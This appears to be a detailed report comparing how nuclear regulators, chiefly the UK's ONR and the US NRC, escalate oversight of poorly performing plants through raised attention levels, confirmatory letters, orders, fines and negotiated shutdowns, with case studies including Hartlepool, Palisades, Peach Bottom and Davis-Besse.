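Inspections resumed in some form. ONR's *Hartlepool inspection ID 54739* (2026) reports that people often used monitoring equipment with too little rigour. EDF immediately strengthened supervision, so ONR did not open a regulatory issue but said it would keep watching.

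In July EDF extended the station's working life by two years, to March 2030. World Nuclear News' *EDF extends life of UK's Heysham 1 and Hartlepool* (2026) reports that EDF first reviewed the condition of the boilers and graphite cores, as well as its supply chain and workforce planning. The highest attention level did not prevent the extension, even though the site inspector had listed life extension among the pressures on the station.

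Hartlepool was still at that level in October 2026, when ONR published its latest annual report. ONR found "a consistent increase in the number of events on site", as quoted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). Most of these events concerned site health and safety, and some harmed workers. ONR still considered the station safe to operate. According to Pashby, EDF reported 36 incidents between January 2025 and May 2026, and 35 were rated "without safety significance". That rating presumably refers to nuclear safety, given the injuries.

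The NRC would probably have reacted later to such a record. It leaves most workplace safety at American plants to another agency, so burns and hearing damage would not have counted in the Action Matrix. By including them, ONR treats carelessness about everyday hazards as a possible sign of wider problems. It found wider problems at Hartlepool within the year, but one station is too little evidence that injuries are a reliable warning.

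### How long sites stay at a raised level

Raised attention is unusual among British power stations. In ONR's table for March 2025, only five licensed sites had a raised attention level for all or part of their work, and Hartlepool was the only power station among them. Sites at a raised level tend to stay there for years.

| Site or company | Raised level | Duration and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AWE Burghfield | Enhanced | About eight years; back to routine in 2022 |
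| Dungeness B | Enhanced | Late 2018 to 2022; back to routine after EDF had decided to close it |
| EDF's corporate centre, for cyber security | Enhanced in 2022, significantly enhanced in 2023 | Still at the highest level in the October 2025 report |
| Hartlepool | Enhanced in 2025, significantly enhanced in March 2026 | Still at the highest level in October 2026 |

Dungeness B, on England's south coast, returned to routine attention even though its reactors never restarted. Both had shut down in October 2018, and ONR moved the station to enhanced attention later that year because of corrosion in concealed systems, other ageing problems, and concerns about safety management and culture. EDF spent more than two years on repairs before announcing in June 2021 that it would not restart the reactors. ONR's *Nuclear sites move from enhanced to routine regulatory attention after safety improvements*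 reports "significant and sustained" improvements at the station. These were probably real, although nobody tested them on a running reactor, and they would still matter while the station removed its fuel.

They also did not prevent a serious accident. In June 2022, within months of the return to routine attention, a falling two-tonne counterweight badly injured a scaffolder at Dungeness B. EDF and a contractor were fined a total of £633,333 in the case, which ended in November 2024. ONR then gave the station enhanced attention for conventional health and safety alone and kept its overall level at routine. By that time the station was ahead of its targets for removing fuel, and the hazard from its reactors was low.

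EDF's cyber security is the clearest case of a regulator increasing its attention after an operator broke a promise. ONR raised the company to enhanced attention in 2022 because of weaknesses in governance, compliance and technical controls. EDF agreed to provide a complete and fully resourced improvement plan by the end of March 2023 but did not, and ONR moved it to the highest level of attention, as Computer Weekly's *Nuclear regulator raps EDF over cyber compliance* reports. EDF said its existing arrangements left no risk to plant safety.

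Besides the higher rating, ONR issued two security directions, which are binding instructions, in 2023–24 and opened a regulatory issue at the most serious grade. After EDF completed the work the directions required, ONR closed both directions and lowered the issue by one grade. It left EDF's attention level unchanged, however, because it said the company still had to show that its new governance and risk management arrangements worked as part of normal business.

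Both main sites of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, have returned to routine attention. Burghfield had safety and culture problems for about eight years. AWE did not develop the improvement programme that ONR credits with the recovery until 2017, several years after ONR raised its level of attention. ONR returned the site to routine attention in 2022 after seeing sustained safe operation and more proactive management.

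Aldermaston also moved to routine attention in March 2025, after ONR closed two long-standing regulatory issues there, about staffing capability and decommissioning, and judged that the site could manage its own safety without extra supervision. Workers had accidentally damaged an explosive component in August 2024, which led to an improvement notice, and ONR was still investigating a July 2023 death on a construction site there. Routine attention therefore means that ONR trusts the licensee to deal with its problems, even if some remain unresolved.

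Directors must check that ONR's approach to a site will return the site to routine attention "over an acceptable timeframe", but the framework sets no maximum. If a site's attention level has not changed since the previous year, the director has to consider whether the site is making progress and whether the approach still makes sense. This yearly check might have exposed the slow start at Burghfield, but it does not require ONR to use a stronger power after a set number of years.

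### Sweden, France and Canada

Sweden's radiation safety authority, SSM, placed the Ringhals plant, on the west coast, under what it calls special supervision in July 2009, after repeated failures to follow procedures. SSM required Ringhals to report on its improvement work, inspected it more closely, and lifted the special supervision in 2013. The Oskarshamn plant, on the Baltic coast, entered special supervision in December 2012 because of persistent weaknesses in how its operator managed safety, and remained under it for several years. In 2015 its owners decided to close the two older of its three reactors, mainly because they were no longer profitable, and kept the third running. As at Dungeness B, the regulator was supervising a recovery while the owner decided whether it was worth the money.

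The French regulator placed two EDF plants under reinforced surveillance, Belleville on the Loire in 2017 and Flamanville on the Channel coast in 2019. At Belleville it was concerned about declining standards of operation and how the plant handled equipment faults. At Flamanville the problems included poor maintenance and corrosion affecting the emergency diesel generators, and both reactors had very long outages. EDF had to carry out recovery plans, and inspectors visited more often. Each plant spent roughly three years under reinforced surveillance before the regulator accepted that the improvement would last, and both continued operating.

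Canada's nuclear regulator has a different tool because it decides how long each licence lasts. It can give a weak operator a short licence, and the operator must then justify itself again at a public renewal hearing. Power stations with good records now typically get ten years or more, but two years was once normal. In late 1996 the regulator of the time renewed the licence of the Pickering station, near Toronto, for only about six months because its performance was declining. The following year, after a highly critical review by outside experts, the station's owner, Ontario Hydro, decided to lay up seven of its older reactors, including four at Pickering.

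Under a short licence, permission to operate runs out unless the operator makes a case for renewal, so the regulator does not have to prove that the plant has become bad enough for action. The expiry date is also public and hard to postpone quietly, whereas ONR can leave a site at enhanced attention for eight years. The drawback is that the operator's managers must prepare for a hearing while they are supposed to be repairing the plant. If the repairs are late, the regulator has to choose between another short renewal and letting the authority to operate lapse, and repeated short renewals would soon put little pressure on the operator. ONR could not use short licences under present law, because a British site licence has no expiry date.

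## Letters, orders and fines that bind an operator to repairs

Extra inspections show a regulator what is wrong at a plant, but they do not oblige the owner to repair anything. To require repairs, the NRC has written instruments that range in strength from a notice that the owner has broken a rule to an order issued without the owner's agreement. It can also impose a fine.

Most violations never lead to a binding letter, an order or a fine. The NRC normally records a reactor violation of very low significance without citing it, and the licensee deals with it in its own repair programme. More serious cases lead to "escalated" action, meaning a notice for a significant violation, a fine or an order. The NRC took 71 such actions in 2025, 23 of them at operating reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

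The NRC sets out its enforcement principles in the Enforcement Policy and the working instructions in the Enforcement Manual. Neither is a regulation. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Guidance*, an enforcement action remains valid even if the staff departed from the Manual, so an owner cannot escape an order on that ground.

### Six instruments

| Instrument | Who prepares it | Must the licensee agree? | Is it enforceable in itself? | Who can ask for a hearing? | How it closes |
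|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of violation | Usually the regional office | No | It cites a rule that already binds the licensee, and can require a written reply | Nobody, unless a fine or order follows | The NRC accepts the reply and checks the repairs |
| Demand for information | The responsible office, with headquarters' approval | No | Yes: the licensee must answer under oath | Nobody | The NRC reviews the answer and decides whether to act |
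| Request under 10 CFR 50.54(f) | Usually the reactor office at headquarters | No | Yes: the licensee must answer under oath | Nobody | The NRC reviews the answer |
| Confirmatory action letter | Usually the regional office | Yes | No, apart from a duty to report | Nobody | The issuing office closes it in writing |
| Confirmatory order | NRC staff, after agreeing terms with the licensee | Yes | Yes | Other people it adversely affects; the licensee gives up its right | Inspectors check that the licensee has met the terms |
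| Order without consent | A regional or headquarters office, with the enforcement office and NRC lawyers | No | Yes | The licensee, and other people it adversely affects | The licensee complies, or the NRC relaxes or withdraws the order |

A notice of violation adds no new duty to repair, because the licensee already had to obey the rule.

A demand for information is closer to a threat. The NRC (2024) tells its staff in the Enforcement Manual to use one only when a poor answer would probably lead to an order or other enforcement action. The Manual's model wording requires the licensee to explain "why the NRC can have confidence" in whatever is in doubt. If the licensee doesn't reply, the NRC considers modifying, suspending or revoking the licence. Contractors can also receive a demand, but under the rules in eCFR they may decline to answer.

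A request under 10 CFR 50.54(f) carries the same duty to answer under oath but need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, so the NRC can send the same request to the whole industry. In October 1996, the discoveries at Millstone led it to ask all licensees how they knew their plants still matched the approved design. In March 2012, after Fukushima, it asked licensees to reassess earthquake and flood hazards. Before sending a request, NRC staff must show that the safety question justifies the work of answering, unless the purpose is to check compliance with the existing licence.

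### The confirmatory action letter

The confirmatory action letter has less legal force than a demand for information, but the NRC uses it to get far more from an owner. It is also the only regulatory action that the Action Matrix requires for a plant in Column 4. The August 2025 Enforcement Policy (NRC, 2025) defines it as a letter confirming a "voluntary agreement to take certain actions" to remove significant concerns. These can include an outside audit, repairs, retraining, a temporary halt to operations, or a promise not to restart without the NRC's approval.

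The Manual states that the letter creates no legally binding commitments except a reporting duty under section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act. The licensee must notify the NRC if it understands its promises differently from the letter, if it cannot keep to the schedule, and when it has finished the work. A licensee can therefore miss a repair date without breaking the law, provided it reports this to the NRC.

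If the licensee breaks a promise in the letter, the NRC can respond with a notice of deviation (which asks for an explanation), a demand for information, or an order that makes the promise legally binding. The order is the strongest direct penalty for breaking the promise. The NRC can still punish any violation of its rules that led to the letter.

The agreement is voluntary in law but less so in practice. The staff should use a letter only for problems serious enough that they would probably issue an order if the licensee refused. The Manual also calls for an order instead of a letter in these cases:

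- the licensee will apparently not agree to actions that the staff consider necessary;
- there is a question about the licensee's integrity;
- there is "some likelihood" that the licensee will not keep its promises;
- the staff conclude that a letter would not achieve the result they want.

The NRC also cannot use a letter to remove a particular person from licensed work, because that person would have a right to a hearing, which a letter does not provide.

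A letter's main advantage is convenience. For a reactor, the regional administrator signs it and the director of the reactor office at headquarters must agree, but the enforcement office need not approve it. The NRC decides case by case whether to inspect before closing a letter, though inspectors must confirm the work at a plant in Column 4. The NRC can tell the owner by telephone that the work is acceptable, so the plant can restart before the written closure arrives. It does not routinely announce these letters to the press, so an owner may find a letter less embarrassing than an order.

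After the NRC's inspector general audited the use of these letters, the agency added the auditors' recommendations to its *Enforcement Manual* (2013). The enforcement office must now track every letter and arrange periodic audits. The Policy's definition changed again in February 2026, but the main changes the NRC (2026) lists do not include making the letter binding.

### Orders with and without consent

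A confirmatory order makes the same kind of agreement legally binding. Breaking it is a violation, for which the NRC can fine the licensee or revoke its licence.

People other than the operator can also request a hearing on an NRC order, but this right is of little use to critics who think the order's terms are too weak. In 1983 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to grant a hearing to the attorney general of Massachusetts, who wanted stronger measures at the Pilgrim plant than an NRC order required. The court accepted that the NRC could limit any hearing to whether the order was justified.

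An order issued without the operator's consent needs more preparation, because the NRC may have to defend it at a hearing. The staff must tell the commissioners about every enforcement order beforehand. They must also consult the commissioners before taking any action that affects a plant's operation and requires weighing the radiation risk of running the plant against the harm to public health, safety or security of not running it.

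Many confirmatory orders come out of mediation, in which a neutral third party helps the NRC and the operator negotiate. The NRC offers it in cases of suspected wrongdoing, such as falsified records or retaliation against a worker who raised a safety concern, and in other serious cases that could lead to a fine. Either side can leave at any time. The talks are confidential, but the NRC normally publishes the resulting order and announces it to the press.

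Mediation is not available for violations that the NRC has graded by colour under the Reactor Oversight Process. A plant that reaches Column 4 because of two yellow findings therefore gets a letter with little legal force, while a plant where one supervisor falsified a record may end up with a binding order. An order binds an owner more firmly than a letter does, but the NRC's ordinary procedures don't reserve orders for the plants in the steepest decline.

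### Palisades and its leaking tank

Palisades, a nuclear plant on the Michigan shore of Lake Michigan, had a leaking tank above its control room. The tank held water for refuelling and emergency reactor cooling. Entergy, the operator, shut the reactor down in June 2012 to repair the tank, and in July the NRC recorded Entergy's promises about the leaks in a confirmatory action letter. The tank leaked again the following spring, and about 79 gallons of slightly radioactive water reached the lake in May 2013. Entergy again shut the plant down and repaired the tank.

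The NRC also investigated how the company had handled the leaks and identified apparent violations. The two sides went to mediation, and on 16 May 2016 the NRC issued a confirmatory order. NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists Entergy's main promises:

- to make sure that staff at the site understood the lessons of the case;
- to share those lessons with other reactor licensees;
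- to review the relevant procedures and revise them where necessary;
- to change its public outreach programme.

In return, the NRC agreed not to issue a notice of violation or propose a fine. The violations therefore remained "apparent", and the NRC never formally decided whether Entergy had broken the rules. The fine it gave up was probably small, since the usual amount for a violation of moderate significance at a power reactor was then $70,000.

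To close an order like this, inspectors have to establish that the licensee has kept its commitments and that its corrective actions are adequate. NRC's *Follow-up on Traditional Enforcement Actions* (2026) is the current procedure. In December 2025 the NRC added guidance on recording these inspections and tracking orders, according to NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2025). For the Palisades terms, an inspector can easily check whether the licensee kept its commitments by looking at training records and revised procedures. It is much harder to tell whether staff would report the next leak promptly.

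This was the third mediated order at Palisades in less than four and a half years. The first, in January 2012, followed an incident in which a reactor operator left the controls without handing over properly or getting permission. The second, in July 2014, concerned a security supervisor who was not qualified for the post. In both cases, as in the third, the NRC gave up the notice and the fine. The three cases suggest that the first two orders had not made Entergy much more careful in general. They do not prove that the company broke its earlier promises, because they had little in common technically.

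### Whether promises replace enforcement

Mediation can produce a binding order quickly. At Palisades, the 2012 order came about six weeks after mediation and the 2014 order about ten. A 2020 order at Palo Verde in Arizona took about nine weeks, and a 2009 order at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania about thirteen. A contested hearing could easily take longer. But mediation saves time only at the end of the process, and the tank order came almost four years after the first shutdown for the leak.

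Consent also lets the NRC obtain measures that it might struggle to impose. NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) states that one aim of mediation is to obtain broader corrective action than the agency would expect from ordinary enforcement. To settle the case of the operator who left the controls, Entergy agreed to measures that a notice of violation about one operator at one plant would probably not have required. It agreed to present a case study to reactor operators at all its plants and to have the safety culture of the Palisades operations department assessed.

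The NRC also avoids having to prove intent. In the 2014 case, Entergy accepted that the supervisor was unqualified but denied that anyone had broken the rules wilfully. The two sides "agreed to disagree" about this and settled on a remedy. That is sensible if the main aim is to fix the problem, but the public never learns which side was right.

GAO's 1997 report is the best evidence against relying on the remaining argument for consent, that the owner knows its plant best and will work harder on its own plan. At Salem, managers wrote several action plans, set up an independent team to find out why the earlier ones had failed, and repeatedly replaced senior managers. Safety systems still failed, and the owner had to shut the plant down. The NRC let Cooper restart after its 1994 shutdown partly because of the owner's plans and its monitoring of its own progress. An NRC audit later found that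 the owner had not made many of the promised repairs.

The NRC's inspector general described managers at Millstone who would identify a problem and produce a "grandiose" plan. Some improvement would follow, but it did not last. The NRC would then take a year or two to work out whether the plan or the new managers had made a difference. An owner could therefore gain several years by announcing a new plan whenever the old one failed.

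GAO's criticism was mainly about the NRC's willingness to wait for improvement plans, and in 1997 the agency was still only piloting a system to track licensees' promises. A confirmatory order deals with much of this problem because its terms are public and enforceable. A confirmatory action letter deals with less of it because, although the NRC now tracks the letters, it starts work on a binding requirement only after an owner falls behind.

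The Manual calls for an order whenever there is some likelihood that a licensee will not keep its promises. An owner that has already failed to deliver one or two improvement plans would seem to meet that test easily, and many plants in Column 4 will have such an owner. Orders therefore seem a better rule for plants in serious decline. The NRC could still negotiate the terms, since a confirmatory order also requires the owner's consent. It would lose some flexibility over dates and details, but the owner would have a legal duty to finish the work.

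How well a binding order works depends on its terms. The 2009 Peach Bottom order, which followed deliberate misconduct by two employees, required the owner to train its staff and then assess whether the training had worked. That was better than requiring training alone, although the owner still judged its own results.

### How the NRC sets a fine

The NRC can fine a licensee up to $372,240 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. This maximum normally rises with inflation every January. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented collection of the October 2025 price data, and the NRC ended work on that year's increase (*Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026).

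Fines are usually much lower than the maximum allowed for a long violation. The NRC sorts violations outside the colour system into four severity levels. The draft policy attached to *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (2025) describes level I violations as those with serious actual or possible consequences, level II as significant, level III as moderate, and level IV as less serious but more than minor. The August 2025 policy set the base fine for a power reactor at $360,000, and the fine for a level III violation is half that, $180,000.

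The NRC then considers how the owner behaved. It normally imposes no fine for a level III violation that was not wilful and was the owner's first in two years, if the owner corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. In other cases the NRC also considers whether the owner found the problem itself, and it normally doubles the fine if the owner gets credit for neither finding nor correcting it. Leaving discretion aside, a reactor owner's fine for a level III violation is therefore zero, $180,000 or $360,000.

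Ordinary findings under the Reactor Oversight Process, whatever their colour, normally carry no fine unless they had actual consequences, such as a radiation release above the limits. An owner can therefore let a plant decline to Column 4 without paying a fine.

### Fines compared with the cost of an outage

The NRC estimated that a shutdown cost a plant's owner between $249,000 and $310,000 a day in operating costs and replacement electricity, according to GAO. The maximum fine at the time was $110,000 per violation per day. In fiscal year 1996 the NRC fined 28 plants a total of $3.7 million, about what a two-week shutdown would cost the owner of one plant.

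In December 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine for Millstone, the largest up to that time. The record is now the $5.45 million fine it proposed in 2005 for Davis-Besse in Ohio, where boric acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid. That plant was shut for about two years, and its owner spent more than $600 million on repairs and replacement power, or roughly $800,000 a day.

A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At current wholesale prices of $40 to $60 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses between $960,000 and $1.44 million in sales each day the reactor is shut down. The owner saves a little on fuel but still has to pay staff, and repairs cost extra.

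| Fine | Amount | Cost of a day's outage | Outage of equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one violation on one day, 1997 | $110,000 | $249,000 to $310,000 | 9 to 11 hours |
| Millstone, for the 1993 steam leak | $237,500 | $249,000 to $310,000 | 18 to 23 hours |
| Salem, all fines in fiscal year 1996 | $600,000 | $249,000 to $310,000 | About 2 days |
| Millstone, 1997 | $2.1 million | $249,000 to $310,000 | 7 to 8 days |
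| Davis-Besse, 2005 | $5.45 million | About $800,000 | About 7 days |
| Maximum for one violation on one day, 2026 | $372,240 | $960,000 to $1.44 million | 6 to 9 hours |

The maximum fine has more than tripled since 1997, but it is still less than a plant's owner loses in half a day of outage. Even the two largest fines were only about as much as the owners would lose in a week of outage, and both plants were shut for far longer than that.

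The NRC could impose larger fines by charging for each day of a violation. At the maximum rate, one violation lasting 30 days would cost the owner about $11.2 million, roughly as much as 8 to 12 days of outage. Three or four such violations at once would cost about as much as keeping the plant shut for those 30 days. But the staff must consult the Commission before proposing daily fines. Under the Policy, a fine also should not be so large that it puts the owner out of business or harms its ability to operate safely. The NRC is supposed to use an order if it wants to stop a plant.

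An owner therefore has much more reason to fear a long shutdown than a fine. NRC policy reflects this. When a plant is in a long shutdown because of generally poor performance, the agency may waive notices and fines for older violations that the owner finds during its recovery programme. The violations must not be wilful or of the highest severity, and the restart must depend on the NRC's agreement. The owner can search for faults without adding to its fines, and the idle reactor gives it a strong reason to fix them.

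The financial pressure of a shutdown is weaker where state regulators let a utility recover the cost of replacement power from its customers. It can also give an owner a reason to keep a faulty plant running, as Millstone's owner did during the 1993 steam leak. The NRC called the episode "egregious" but fined the owner less than a one-day shutdown would have cost.

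## How a failing plant is brought to a stop

A long shutdown costs an owner far more than a fine. A regulator can bring about such a shutdown by ordering a running reactor to stop, or by waiting for the owner to stop it, usually under pressure, and then refusing to let it restart. The second route, called a negotiated shutdown, is by far the more common in the United States.

In 1997 GAO wrote that the NRC had only once ordered an operating plant to shut down, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. But *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 38 American reactors that shut for at least a year to restore safety margins in the 27 years after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Almost all of those shutdowns must have begun with a breakdown or a decision by the owner.

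### How many running reactors the NRC has ordered to stop

GAO had given a different number ten years earlier, in August 1987, when it counted five operating plants that the NRC had closed in the previous 25 years. The NRC closed four of them in 1979 and Peach Bottom later.

The 1979 orders followed the discovery that Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, had used a computer program that wrongly let some of the earthquake forces on a pipe cancel one another out. When its engineers recalculated part of the piping at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, several pipes exceeded the allowable stress, according to an NRC notice. The NRC ordered five plants shut on 13 March, according to one of its letters, one more than GAO counted. GAO may have counted the two reactors at Surry in Virginia as one plant, or left out Surry 2, which had already stopped to have its steam generators replaced. The owners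 had to repeat more than 200 computer runs, and the NRC expected the reactors to restart between late April and early June at best.

The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 happened in Unit 2. The plant's other reactor, Unit 1, was already shut down after refuelling. In July the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut, and it did not restart until October 1985. The order doesn't contradict GAO's statement, because Unit 1 was not running when the NRC issued it.

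GAO's two reports also leave out orders to shut reactors down for pipe inspections. In July 1983 the NRC ordered five reactors shut within 30 days so that their pipes could be checked for cracks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. An unnamed source in NZPA's *N-reactors must close* said the owners had refused repeated requests to shut them down voluntarily. The orders may not have taken effect in that form, which would explain why GAO did not count them.

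| Date | Reactors | What the NRC did | Were they running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1975 | 23 boiling-water reactors | Told the owners to stop within 20 days and inspect pipes for cracks | Many of them |
| March 1979 | Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee, Surry 1 and 2 | Ordered a stop while the owners recalculated pipe stresses | Four, on GAO's count |
| July 1979 | Three Mile Island 1 | Ordered it to stay shut | No |
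| July 1983 | Five reactors | Reportedly ordered a stop within 30 days to inspect pipes for cracks | Apparently |
| March 1987 | Peach Bottom 2 and 3 | Ordered both shut because of how the company ran them | Unit 3 only |

The count therefore depends on which reasons for an order are included. For bad management, GAO's figure of one is right, and that order stopped one running reactor, Peach Bottom 3. Including the pipe-stress orders brings the total to five reactors, and including the 1983 orders would bring it to ten. The 1975 inspections would add as many as 23 more, though those stops were short. The NRC does not appear to have ordered any running power reactor to stop since 1987.

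### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two large reactors at Peach Bottom from a shared control room. On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received information that operators were sleeping on duty there. The NRC confirmed this within a week. On 31 March it gave the company 36 hours to bring Unit 3 to a cold shutdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. It also told the company to keep Unit 2 shut, which was already down for refuelling.

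The operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months, mostly on the night shift. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, adds that they sometimes left the control room unattended, played video games and read material unrelated to their work. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time.

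The NRC had seen some of these problems before. In June 1985 an inspector found an operator at the controls of Unit 3 with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to make the inspector think he was. The NRC met with the company about it but let the plant keep running. It had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for staff errors, and in June 1986 it imposed a further fine of $200,000 for the same kind of error. That month it also reported a "complacent attitude" towards procedures, and its most senior staff official wrote to the company's chairman.

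Thomas Murley, head of the NRC's reactor office, described these warnings to Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988. The file that holds his testimony also contains *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987), which records a third-hand claim that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector.

The NRC issued the 1987 order because it had lost confidence in the plant's managers, not because equipment had failed. It concluded that managers at every level knew or should have known that operators were sleeping on duty, and had done too little or nothing to stop it. The NRC therefore no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would protect the public, which is the legal standard for letting a plant run. On that basis it called continued operation an immediate threat, without having to show that an accident was likely.

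The order required a detailed plan for safe operation before the NRC would consider a restart. In its first plan, in August 1987, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant, delays in training new operators, an outdated culture and slowness at head office. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency put its review on hold in October. The plan did not deal with the company's inability to find its own problems or connect the causes to the proposed remedies. Murley said the company had also failed to admit in the plan that senior managers had missed what was happening.

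The American nuclear industry also pressured those managers. Its utilities fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates their plants and normally keeps its criticism private. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Philadelphia Electric's directors that the episode was an embarrassment to the industry. He saw little sign that the company's way of managing its nuclear plants had changed or soon would. The NRC could repeatedly refuse the company's restart plans, but INPO told the board that the problem was the people writing them. The company's chairman and its president both left that year.

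Philadelphia Electric replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, and about half of the replacements came from outside the company. It put a licensed operator with a degree in charge of each shift and set up a separate nuclear organisation. It began promoting people for performance instead of seniority, and offered operators careers away from shift work. It retrained the operators who stayed.

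The NRC's inspectors told Commissioner James Curtiss in March 1989 that they saw no serious obstacle to a restart, but that attitudes would take longer to change. They also thought the company might be concentrating on its operators and neglecting other programmes. Curtiss was concerned that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within ten months, barely enough time to get both reactors running.

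In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order. Curtiss was abroad, and Kenneth Rogers abstained because he had once sat on the company's board. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the NRC's largest up to then, but it was less than the average cost of four days of the shutdown.

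The order forced a thorough change of management, though this took two years. The NRC issued it only after somebody reported how widespread the sleeping was. An inspector had seen one operator asleep in 1985, but that had not been enough to prompt an order.

### Owners who stopped before an order came

Peach Bottom was one of several badly run plants of its time. In 1987 GAO reviewed five others that had run for years with serious problems the NRC knew about. An accident or the owner shut down four of them.

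- **Davis-Besse, Ohio.** In 1979 the NRC recommended a third emergency pump to supply water to the steam generators. The owner did not agree to install it until 1984. In June 1985, before it was in place, the plant lost all its normal and emergency supplies of this water. The NRC kept the reactor shut until December 1986 and admitted that it had waited too long to require the pump.
- **Rancho Seco, California.** A control system lost power in December 1985 and the reactor cooled too fast. NRC staff had recommended remedies for this weakness in about 1979, but the owner had not carried them out.
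- **Pilgrim, Massachusetts.** The NRC had criticised the plant's managers for years. Performance improved in places and then slipped back, until the owner shut the plant in April 1986.
- **Browns Ferry, Alabama.** The NRC met the Tennessee Valley Authority, the owner, 13 times during a single assessment period. In July 1984 it issued an order confirming the authority's improvement plan. The authority still had to shut all three reactors the following year.
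- **Brunswick, North Carolina.** The owner had failed to carry out required safety tests, and neither it nor the NRC noticed for years. The NRC ordered a broad improvement programme in December 1982, two years after it had become aware of wider problems.

Browns Ferry shows the limits of binding orders. The Tennessee Valley Authority's promises became legally binding in 1984, but it still could not keep the plant running.

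An NRC official explained to GAO why so few cases end in a shutdown order. When the NRC finds a problem serious enough to justify a shutdown order, it first talks to the owner. If the owner won't act, the NRC can send an order to "show cause", which requires the owner to explain why the plant should not close. Owners have stopped their plants at that stage rather than wait for the next order. In these five cases the NRC did not send a show-cause order.

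The NRC's position is much stronger once a reactor is shut down. In July 1988 it listed seven reactors that could not restart without its permission: two at Peach Bottom, three at Browns Ferry, and one each at Pilgrim and Sequoyah in Tennessee. The NRC had ordered only one of the seven to stop while it was running. An order or agreement that bars a restart gives the regulator the same control over an idle plant, whatever the reason it shut down, and spares the regulator the harder decision to stop a plant that is generating electricity.

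The drawback is that the plant keeps running until its owner chooses to stop it or an accident forces it to stop. Davis-Besse ran for six years with a known weakness before it stopped in 1985.

### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2004

The NRC came close to issuing another shutdown order in November 2001, again at Davis-Besse. In the preceding year, operators at four plants had found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the lid of the reactor vessel. Cracks running around a nozzle were the most dangerous, because if one went all the way round, the pressure inside could throw out the nozzle and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their lids by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

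By mid-November only FirstEnergy, the operator of Davis-Besse, had not agreed to a date the NRC would accept. It wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. The operators of the other six American reactors of the same make had all found cracks, and at three of those reactors some cracks ran around the nozzle. The NRC told FirstEnergy that Davis-Besse probably had cracks too.

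The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, traced what happened next in a report of December 2002 that Arora (2013), in *Davis-Besse*, reproduces:

- **16 November.** The director of the reactor office sent a draft shutdown order to the NRC's executive director. The covering memo stated that without inspections the NRC could not be sure of protecting the public after 31 December. The agency's lawyers had no objection.
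- **21 November.** The executive director forwarded the draft to the commissioners.
- **27 November.** A senior manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, explained that the order was with the commissioners, and asked whether the company could offer anything to avoid it. The company sent a list that afternoon.
- **28 November.** FirstEnergy formally offered to shut the plant on 16 February. Until then it would run the reactor slightly cooler, keep more backup systems available and give its operators extra training. NRC staff met to discuss the offer.
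- **29 November.** The director accepted it.

A meeting of between 12 and 16 people decided the outcome on 28 November. An associate director asked them to choose between the offer and the order, and three chose the order. He then asked whether they expected a nozzle to fail, or anything else serious to happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely. Steven Long, one of the three, later told the commissioners that the vote had been a show of hands and that managers substantially outnumbered technical reviewers in the room.

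The staff could answer yes to the second question much more easily than to the first. The NRC had drafted the order because it lacked assurance that the plant was safe, and the staff had learned nothing new about the state of the lid. They had agreed only that an accident was improbable in the next eleven weeks. Most badly run plants, including Peach Bottom in 1987, would pass that test in most weeks.

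FirstEnergy shut the plant on 16 February as agreed. In March its workers found a hole in the lid beside one of the nozzles. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. GAO (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American plant since Three Mile Island. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the fuel would probably have melted.

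### The dispute over the delay

The inspector general found that the decision to let the plant run past December was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company had explained to NRC officials what an extra shutdown, only months before the planned one, would cost. Because the electricity market had opened to competition, FirstEnergy's shareholders would have borne more of that cost. The NRC had also made it a goal to reduce unnecessary burdens on licensees.

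The inspector general also found that staff asked for absolute proof of a fault before closing a plant, although the law requires only a lack of reasonable assurance. Several officials also disliked the idea of an order because it would give the owner a "black eye" and might harm its credit rating. The owner might also contest it, and one official said the NRC tried to put itself in a position where it was certain to win.

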